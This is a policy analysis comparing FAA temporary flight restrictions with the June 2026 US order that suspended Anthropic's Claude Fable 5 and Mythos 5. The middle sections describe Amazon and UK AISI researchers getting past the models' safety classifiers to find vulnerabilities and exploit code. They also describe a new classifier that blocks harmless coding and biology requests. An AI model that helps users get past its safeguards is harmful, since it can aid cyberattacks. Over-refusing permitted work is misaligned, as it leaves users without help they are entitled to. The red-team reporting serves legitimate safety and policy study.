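# Temporary restrictions on AI deployment modelled on airspace closures

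## How airspace is closed at short notice and reopened

A temporary flight restriction (TFR) is a US legal limit on flying in a defined volume of airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, imposes TFRs around wildfires, toxic gas leaks, rocket launches and presidential visits. It announces each one in a NOTAM, a notice to pilots about temporary conditions that affect flight. A restriction can take effect as soon as the notice is published and may last an afternoon or several weeks. The FAA lifts it once the reason for it has gone.

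Artificial intelligence poses a similar problem. After a developer releases a model to millions of users, the developer may learn, or a government may come to believe, that some of them could use it to cause serious harm. In June 2026, a US government order took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for nineteen days. A temporary deployment restriction is a time-limited order or decision that limits who may use a deployed AI model, or for what. Whether developers and regulators could run such restrictions the way the FAA runs TFRs depends on how TFRs work in practice and which features of flying make them effective.

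### The notice and the restriction it carries

A NOTAM is a message that sometimes carries a legal restriction called a temporary flight restriction (TFR). The FAA's *What is a NOTAM?* describes a NOTAM as a notice of information that flight crews need but that was "not known far enough in advance to be publicized by other means". NOTAMs report only abnormal conditions.

Most NOTAMs give pilots information without restricting what they do. The FAA's *Notice to Airmen (NOTAM)* (2026), the order that governs the notice service, defines twenty keywords, such as runway, taxiway, obstruction, navigation aid and communications, and every US notice opens with one of them. A typical notice reports slush on a runway, a crane near an airport or a radio beacon that is out of service, and the pilot decides how to respond. The keyword "AIRSPACE" covers both TFRs and warnings about parachute jumping. The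 order's instructions on unusual activity in special-use airspace, such as military training areas, state that a notice of that activity is an advisory, while a TFR restricts movement.

The FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFR) and Flight Limitations* (2015) defines a TFR as a "regulatory action" that temporarily keeps certain aircraft out of a defined area to protect people or property in the air or on the ground. A pilot who flies into a TFR without permission has therefore broken a rule, whereas ignoring a notice about a crane may just be careless.

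The FAA needs temporary flight restrictions (TFRs) because pilots fly under two sets of rules. Under instrument flight rules, pilots file a flight plan and follow clearances from air traffic control, so a controller can steer them around a hazard. Under visual flight rules, they navigate and avoid other aircraft by looking out of the window, and across much of the country they need no clearance and might never speak to a controller. In an appendix on rocket launches, the FAA calls the TFR the "only legal means" it has of blocking airspace below 18,000 feet to both groups. Around busier airports, where controllers already manage the traffic, existing procedures should normally cover an incident without a TFR, according to the FAA's *Prohibited, Restricted, and Other Areas*.

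### One restriction from request to cancellation

The FAA closes airspace around disasters under 14 CFR 91.137, *Temporary flight restrictions in the vicinity of disaster/hazard areas* (2014). This federal regulation directs the head of the FAA to issue a NOTAM designating an area and specifying the hazard whenever that official finds a restriction necessary to protect people and property from a hazard linked to an incident on the ground (paragraph (a)(1)), give disaster relief aircraft a safe place to work (paragraph (a)(2)), or prevent an unsafe crowd of sightseeing aircraft (paragraph (a)(3)).

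A wildfire normally falls under (a)(2), because the main danger is a collision with firefighting aircraft. The FAA's NOTAM order contains a sample notice for a fire near Missoula, Montana. A restriction like that one would go through the following steps.

Closing the airspace over a fire usually starts when the incident commander, who runs the firefighting effort, or someone acting for the commander requests a temporary flight restriction (TFR) from the local dispatch office. Sometimes a dispatcher or aviation manager sees the need first and tells the commander. The *Agency TFR Request Form*, part of the standards that US fire agencies share through the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), describes both routes. The NWCG's *Temporary Flight Restriction Request Form* (2026) is about a page long and asks for the centre point, radius, ceiling, radio frequency, a 24-hour telephone number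 and the expected duration. The duration should be estimated no more than two weeks ahead for a wildfire and two days ahead for a planned burn.

The request then reaches the FAA. The FAA divides the United States among regional control centres (formally, air route traffic control centers), and Missoula belongs to the one at Salt Lake City. Under *Temporary Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Disaster/Hazard Areas*, the FAA's instructions to its own staff, the manager of that centre may issue a restriction under (a)(1) or (a)(2) without approval from headquarters. A restriction on sightseers under (a)(3) needs that approval. So does one arising from a police operation, which the FAA's director of system operations security or a deputy must approve in advance. The FAA thus leaves the decision to regional managers for leaks, eruptions and fires, where delay does the most harm.

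The manager has to judge whether the request is warranted, but little paperwork is required. The centre logs who asked and for which organisation, what is happening, how long the restriction will probably last, which agency is in charge on the scene, and where the area lies. There is no hearing, and pilots have no chance to object before the closure takes effect. This is tolerable largely because the claim behind the request is easy to check. Whether a fire is burning outside Missoula, for example, is a simple question of fact, and the log includes a telephone number for the people fighting it.

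Next the text of the notice goes to the US NOTAM Office, which issues it. The FAA's NOTAM order fixes what a TFR notice must contain and in what sequence:

- the control centre, the state and the nearest town;
- the words "TEMPORARY FLIGHT RESTRICTIONS" and the legal basis, down to the subparagraph;
- the activity that requires the restriction;
- the area, as a radius around a latitude and longitude, with a lower and an upper limit;
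- any exceptions, with the office that can approve them and how to reach it;
- the FAA facility that coordinates, with its telephone number;
- the start and end times.

The sample notice for Missoula restricts flight under 91.137(a)(2) within 3 nautical miles of a stated point, from the surface to 10,000 feet, to provide a safe environment for firefighting aircraft. Pilots with a reason to enter can contact the body in charge, the Missoula dispatch office of the state's natural resources department, using the telephone number and radio frequency in the notice. The notice also lists Salt Lake centre as the FAA contact.

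The notice service sends the text to flight service stations, which brief pilots before they fly, and to outside companies that provide the same kind of briefing. Pilots can also check an online list and a map of current restrictions, both listed as sources in the FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)*. Controllers route instrument traffic around the area, and the FAA instructs its facilities to reach all affected pilots "by all possible means". Pilots are still responsible for finding out about restrictions and must use all available information when planning a flight. All this depends on the notice system, which failed in January 2023 and caused a nationwide ground stop, according to the magazine *Flying*.

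If the fire service tells the centre that it no longer needs the airspace, the centre must cancel the restriction. If the need has obviously passed and nobody has called, the centre must ask, and cancel if appropriate. Otherwise, the notice lapses at its stated end time. Because nobody can be sure when a fire will be out, the FAA allows the end time of an (a)(1) or (a)(2) restriction to be marked "EST", for estimated, but the notice still expires at that time. The only NOTAMs that do not lapse by themselves are those with "PERM", for permanent, in place of an end time.

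An official who wants to extend a closure has to issue a revised notice before the old one runs out, or the airspace reopens. The FAA also requires cancellations to go to everyone who received the original notice, so pilots learn of a reopening through the same channels as the closure.

### Three grounds, three levels of access

A TFR rarely empties the sky completely, and who may still enter depends on the ground.

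Under (a)(1), an aircraft may enter only if it is taking part in relief work directed by the official in charge on the scene. Air traffic control cannot admit any other aircraft on its own authority. The FAA reserves these "extreme restrictions" for cases such as toxic gas, volcanic eruptions, nuclear accidents and hijackings. Wash from a propeller or rotor can spread a gas cloud over people on the ground, and the gas can also harm the people in the aircraft.

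More kinds of flight may enter airspace closed under (a)(2), which covers wildfires and relief flights after earthquakes or floods. They include relief aircraft, aircraft carrying law enforcement officers, and flights on an instrument plan that air traffic control has approved. A pilot may also fly directly to or from an airport inside the area, or cross it when weather or terrain makes a visual flight above or around it impractical. That pilot must notify the FAA facility named in the notice, must not get in the way of the relief work and must not be there to watch the disaster. Accredited journalists may enter after filing a flight plan, but under the Code of Federal Regulations they must stay above the altitude of the relief aircraft unless the official in charge lets them fly lower.

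The rules under (a)(3) are similar, but they add an exception for people working at the incident or event and omit the altitude rule for journalists. The standard case is an aircraft accident site. The FAA notes that (a)(3) covers only incidents and events connected with a disaster or hazard, so it does not apply to popular spectacles in general.

The exceptions to each restriction depend on how the harm would occur. If any aircraft could make things worse, only responders may enter. If the danger is a collision with a low-flying tanker aircraft, the rule admits flights that a controller can keep clear of the tanker. If the danger is crowding by sightseers, it admits people who have another reason to be there.

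Fire agencies observe this distinction even in the middle of an incident. Planned burns, which land managers light to clear fuel, come under (a)(1). If a planned burn escapes and becomes a wildfire, the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) advises cancelling the first TFR and issuing a new one under (a)(2). The new TFR may cover much the same area, but it changes who may fly there because the operation is different.

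The FAA's stated policy is to keep a restriction's area and duration to the minimum that the situation requires. By default, it limits a disaster restriction to a radius of 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres) and a height of 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) above the surface. The suggested radius on the NWCG form is 7 nautical miles for a wildfire, which encloses more than five times the default area, and 1 nautical mile for a planned burn. The Missoula specimen has the default radius but a much higher ceiling.

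### Other legal bases

Disasters are one of several reasons for a temporary flight restriction. The FAA's circular covers most of the others, and the FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions for Unmanned Aircraft* covers a newer power to restrict drone flights.

| Legal basis | Occasion | FAA office that decides | Particular feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 91.141 | Movements of the president, vice president and other public figures | Director of system operations security | The agency that protects the person makes the request |
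| 14 CFR 91.143 | Space launches and other space flight operations | Headquarters or regional director | Binds US-registered aircraft and pilots with FAA certificates |
| 14 CFR 91.145 | Air shows and major sporting events | Regional director; headquarters for sporting events | Organisers apply at least 45 days ahead |
| 14 CFR 99.7 | Special security instructions | Director of system operations security | The Defense Department or another federal security or intelligence agency makes the request |
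| 49 U.S.C. 44812 | Drones over large public gatherings | Headquarters or regional director | A law enforcement agency applies at least 30 days ahead |

The drone power leaves the FAA less discretion than the others. Under 91.137 the FAA weighs a request and grants it if the facts warrant, but under the U.S. Code's *Temporary flight restrictions for unmanned aircraft* it "shall" impose the restriction when an eligible police body asks, unless one of the listed grounds for refusal applies. Congress limited this near-automatic power to certain large events. An event in an open-air stadium must expect at least 30,000 people, in a venue that has already hosted events under the sporting-event security rules. An event elsewhere must expect at least 100,000, be mainly outdoors and have a fixed boundary. The statute also requires the FAA to publish the restriction at least two days before the event,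 which is possible because such events are scheduled in advance.

A rule for Hawaii, 14 CFR 91.138, limits how long flight restrictions last when the governor requests them to protect an inhabited area within a declared disaster zone. They end after 90 days or when the disaster designation ends, whichever comes first, unless the FAA ends them sooner or extends them at the governor's request. Security restrictions can last much longer. The FAA prints some long-running ones on its aeronautical charts, and a few closures have in effect become permanent.

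### What the system depends on

None of this would work without some facts about flying that the rules take for granted.

The FAA's administrator has, in the agency's words, "sole and exclusive authority" over the navigable airspace of the United States, so a fire chief, a governor and the Secret Service all apply to the FAA for a restriction, and pilots have one regulator to obey. A temporary flight restriction (TFR) applies only in US airspace, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. Beyond that, the FAA can mostly only issue warnings, though it can order US operators and US-registered aircraft to stay out of the airspace of particular foreign countries.

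The agency also closes a defined area, so a pilot can draw the circle on a chart and see whether the route crosses it. (The FAA stretched this idea in 2026 with a drone restriction whose boundary moved.) A pilot flying ten miles away is unaffected, and there is usually a way around. Taking a detour doesn't defeat the restriction, because the FAA wants aircraft to avoid the area.

Pilots are licensed by the FAA and trained to check for notices before a flight and to read them in a format that people outside aviation find hard to read. An aircraft that strays into restricted airspace is large enough to show up on radar or be seen from the ground. The FAA requires the control centre to watch for unauthorised traffic, whether flying under instrument or visual flight rules, and to file a report on every violator. The agency can fine pilots or suspend the certificates they need to fly, and notices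 of presidential and security restrictions must cite the law on the consequences of a violation.

Finally, the hazards end, and someone can tell when they have. Crews put the fire out, the rocket leaves, the president goes home. The agency that asked for the closure is at the scene and usually has no wish to keep the airspace shut longer than necessary. An expiry date two weeks away is a sensible guess for a fire, but it would make much less sense for a hazard that does not end.

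### How an AI model reaches its users

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so how much a restriction can achieve depends heavily on where the weights are.

Most of the best-known AI systems are hosted models, which run on servers that the provider controls. A user's request travels from an app to those servers, and only the answer comes back. Other companies' software reaches the same model through an API, an interface for sending requests automatically. Because everything passes through the provider's machines, the provider can close an account, block a country or switch the whole model off. It can also add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Some users try to get past such safeguards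 with jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Closing a hosted model is easier than closing airspace in one respect, because the provider can stop answering requests and doesn't need to persuade each user to stay out.

But even a hosted model is usually available through more than one channel. Large cloud companies resell other developers' models under their own contracts, and thousands of smaller firms build products using an API. Someone using a program to draft contracts or check code may not know which model it uses. If a restriction covers the developer's own app but not the resellers, most of the model's abilities remain available. Restricting every channel will also stop products whose owners had no warning and no part in the problem.

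Once a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, anyone can download them, run copies on private machines, alter them and pass them on. The developer can take down the original download page, but it cannot switch off the copies as it could a hosted model. Hosted and open-weight models also affect each other through substitution, in which blocked users move to another model or channel that can do the same thing. A user who switches to a second model that can help with a cyberattack is as dangerous as before, whereas a pilot who flies around a fire no longer endangers the firefighters.

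Five parts of the two systems matter most in a comparison. Authority covers who may order a restriction and what they must show first. A few lines in a logbook would be weak grounds for cutting off a product that millions of people use. Scope is what the restriction covers. A restriction on a model can't be defined by a radius, so someone must choose between limits on users, countries, particular abilities and the whole system. Notice has to reach people who hold no licence and have never learned to check for notices, as well as software that depends on an API. Enforcement must deal with users who are hard to identify and copies that nobody can see. Expiry requires an event that ends the hazard. A dangerous ability stays in the model's weights, so the restriction would last until somebody changes the model, improves its safeguards or decides that the danger was smaller than it looked.

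## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The San Francisco company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use such models to find and fix flaws in their own software. It made Fable 5 generally available, with safety classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's safeguards were very important.

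Officials in Washington distrusted Anthropic before Fable 5 appeared. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), drawing partly on The Washington Post, reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

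### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

In the days after the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and the supplier of much of its computing, found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and, according to Herrera and Nolan, added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next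 morning.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 pm Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. The written order came later that afternoon, after the deadline had passed with the models still running, and took effect immediately.

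Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm in an "is-informed" letter signed by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic must apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever located. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to such a person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in California. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top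 AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Reporters who saw the letter disagreed over whether Lutnick had given a reason. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that he had not. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, took the reason to be that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Both readings are defensible, because Lutnick cited a regulation that covers diversion to military intelligence but did not explain why these two models posed that danger or mention any particular evidence. Anthropic said that the only evidence officials had given it by that night was verbal.

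The letter did not bar American citizens from using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order left no time to build one. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 pm. All other Claude models remained available.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump who had earlier run the administration's AI policy, gave the government's side in a post on X the next day. According to his account, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the full hacking ability of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said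 that Amodei declined and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the control, which it wanted to lift once Anthropic patched the flaw. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Another official told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. A White House official quoted in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". In that account, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

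Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no company could release a leading model, because no company knows how to make one that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in this statement, but did so on 30 June, after the controls had ended.

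Both sides agreed that Amazon had got past a safeguard, that Fable 5 had found flaws, and that Anthropic had left the model running after officials asked it to stop. They disagreed about what the safeguard was blocking. Sacks treated it as a barrier between the public and a weapon, so he saw any breach as serious, regardless of what had got through so far. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin around the dangerous ones, and had made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. By its account, the requests Amazon got through all fell within that margin.

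Anthropic's best evidence is a set of comparisons it ran after the order, for which it is the only source. Three less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it. If the results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that a less capable model would not have given. Somebody might still have been able to push the technique further, into abilities that only Mythos has.

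Part of this account has outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions an ordinary defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they had found. She was judging the report, and did not say that she had rerun the tests on other models.

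There is also evidence against Anthropic from a different group of testers. Xander Davies, who leads adversarial testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote on 9 June that he and a colleague had needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to give malicious answers to single questions. With two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row. The Stack quotes Davies as claiming "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Three days later, Anthropic stated that every bypass disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings with no benefit specific to Mythos. Both statements can be true only if weaker models could also have given the malicious answers. It is not known whether the AISI work influenced the US order.

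The government has published less. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That finding would be hard to reconcile with the order, since the old safeguards were in place on 12 June, but it too comes only from Anthropic.

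The claim that the government approved Fable 5 before its release also comes only from people on Anthropic's side. A source close to the company first told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object. Within days, the company was saying that the government had explicitly approved the release.

According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would fit the letter's military-intelligence ground better than a jailbreak of Fable 5 does. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak. Some critics saw the order as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied this, although Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated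 the order. Three days into the shutdown, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the facts were still "murky". It is still unclear how dangerous the bypass was, which is the central question.

An FAA manager asked to close the airspace over a fire can call the people fighting it. Lutnick had a report from a company with a commercial stake in the matter, and specialists could disagree about the danger after reading the same evidence.

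### The terms of the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, and met Commerce officials the next day. According to press accounts, the government asked for guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible. The talks had stalled by Tuesday but later resumed, and the government lifted the order in two stages.

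On Friday, 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that the company had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as keeping the right to change the list "at any time". He also kept the right to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

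The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. Mythos 5 is more dangerous in the wrong hands, but its users were few and known by name, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

A second letter to Brown, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick also announced the withdrawal on X, citing his department's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft restored it on their cloud platforms soon afterwards. The controls had lasted eighteen days, and Fable 5 had been unavailable for nineteen.

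Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety classifier to target the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remainder the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. This self-reported figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

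Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. If those tests are sound, someone who tried the Amazon technique in July may have got much the same help from Opus 4.8. Passing requests to a weaker model makes sense if the aim was to keep people away from abilities that only Mythos has, and an official had told Axios that the administration did not regard weaker models as national security threats. It makes less sense if the vulnerabilities in the report were themselves the danger.

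The other change was a set of promises. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick recorded that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without elaborating. The German broadcaster DW, citing the copy of the June 30 letter that Reuters saw, lists a commitment to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's own list is longer. It undertook to:

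- give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them;
- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- help draw up a voluntary security standard for the industry, alongside a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

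Most of these concern future models. Only the classifier addressed the fault that had prompted the order. It met the condition Sacks had set publicly on the second day, that Anthropic patch the bypass, but fell well short of what officials had reportedly asked for in the first week, which was guardrails that nobody could bypass.

### What the shutdown disrupted

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That presumably counts everyone who could have opened it, since the model had been out for only four days. The Stack wrote at the time that the company must be losing "huge sums" in business from corporate customers, but gave no figure. Anthropic later warned investors in its share-offering prospectus that government actions towards the company could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic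 warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Meanwhile, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they now needed their own controls on the nationality of people using AI.

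Security defenders protested most loudly. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. When SC Media counted, it had 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. They argued that the Amazon technique was essentially secure code review, which defenders need, and that attackers could turn to Chinese open-weight models only months behind the best American ones. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, thought the letter contradicted itself. He said most defenders had never had access to Mythos anyway, because Anthropic limited it to the roughly 200 members of Glasswing.

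Members of Glasswing outside the United States waited longest. The 26 June list covered only American institutions, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its wider group of domestic and foreign partners. The order also hampered some of the people best placed to fix Fable 5's weaknesses. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that AISI could not help Anthropic with them while the ban lasted. The licence requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, until 26 June for Mythos 5 and until 30 June for Fable 5, for which the company was building the new classifier.

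Allied governments objected more to their dependence on Washington than to the reasons for the order. A European Commission spokesman asked that any solution not discriminate against partners. According to Tom's Hardware, politicians in the UK, Canada, France and the Netherlands began calling access to leading models critical infrastructure. The Grenada Chronicle reported that the G7 leaders, who met in France that week, discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access. Axios wrote that the loss of access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

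Some effects outlasted the order. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners at the government's request. In July, Fable 5 users complained that the model had become worse. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a news analysis on DeepLearning.AI's site, mentions blocked questions in basic biology and tighter limits on coding. The coding complaints match what Anthropic had predicted of the new classifier, but the biology complaints are harder to attribute to it because Fable 5 had blocked some biology questions from its first day.

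### The order beside a flight restriction

The table compares the 12 June order with the type of TFR the FAA issues for wildfires. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* is the source for the licence application route.

| | Ordinary wildfire TFR | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | The notice names the hazard and the legal basis, down to the subparagraph | The letter cites legal grounds, including a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but no facts about the models |
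| Scope | A circle around a stated point, by default 3 nautical miles in radius and 2,000 feet high | Both models, for every foreign person anywhere; in practice, every user |
| Notice | The notice service alerts pilot briefers, and pilots can check a public list and map | One letter to one company, effective at once; users heard from Anthropic or the press |
| Exceptions | The rule admits relief aircraft and several other kinds of flight, and the notice gives a number to call | None at first; Anthropic could apply for licences through a government web portal. From 26 June, listed US organisations could use Mythos 5 |
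| End date | The notice has an end time and lapses unless the FAA issues a new one | None; the order ran until a later letter changed or withdrew it |
| Publication | The FAA publishes the notice when it issues the restriction | The government sent the letter privately; Axios broke the news that day and Bloomberg published the text four days later |

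## Who may order a restriction and what they must show

The FAA has clear authority to close the airspace over a wildfire, because Congress gave it control of the airspace by statute and a regulation lists the grounds for closing it. But Congress has passed no statute for suspending a deployed AI model.

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Instead, developers could voluntarily show the government an advanced model up to 30 days before release. A voluntary arrangement does little when a developer declines to withdraw a model it has already released, so officials turned to export law.

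### The dispute over export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It often does this through published rules, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending an is-informed letter. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person in the world.

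Commerce could impose the requirement that took Fable 5 offline without consulting anyone else. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that they had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to, S&P Global reported.

Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter. Under 15 CFR 744.22, BIS can require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown thought public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the military-intelligence ground some factual support. But a rule about a defined list of countries is an unusual basis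 for an order that also covered Canadians and Germans, and the firm knew of no precedent for it.

Both provisions also apply only if there is an export, a re-export or a transfer. Fable 5 is a hosted model, so a customer in Toronto received only its answers, and lawyers disagree about whether anything controlled crossed the border.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government's authority was at least plausible. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer its legal basis. He thought model weights fitted export law best, because they are technology that a recipient can use. But a control on weights alone would have left Fable 5 available to every customer and shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, whose help the company might have needed to repair the model.

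Rozenshtein's more ambitious argument was about the model's answers. The export regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool is arguably controlled technology, which Anthropic would export by sending it to someone abroad. This argument supports a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on how serious the bypass was, the fact Anthropic and the government disputed most.

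The Harvard Law Review essay sets out the case against Commerce. The deemed-export rule, which covers disclosures to foreign persons inside the United States, applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable 5 users see no weights, architecture or source code. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took that view of remote access to software. All three are still on the bureau's website.

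Commerce could reply that a user can extract much of a model's ability without seeing the weights. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the version that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make remote use one. The analogy is good, but it would be weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than recovering source code.

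The essay also responds to the theory about outputs. Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the two models by name, and did not single out any class of answers or identify a controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

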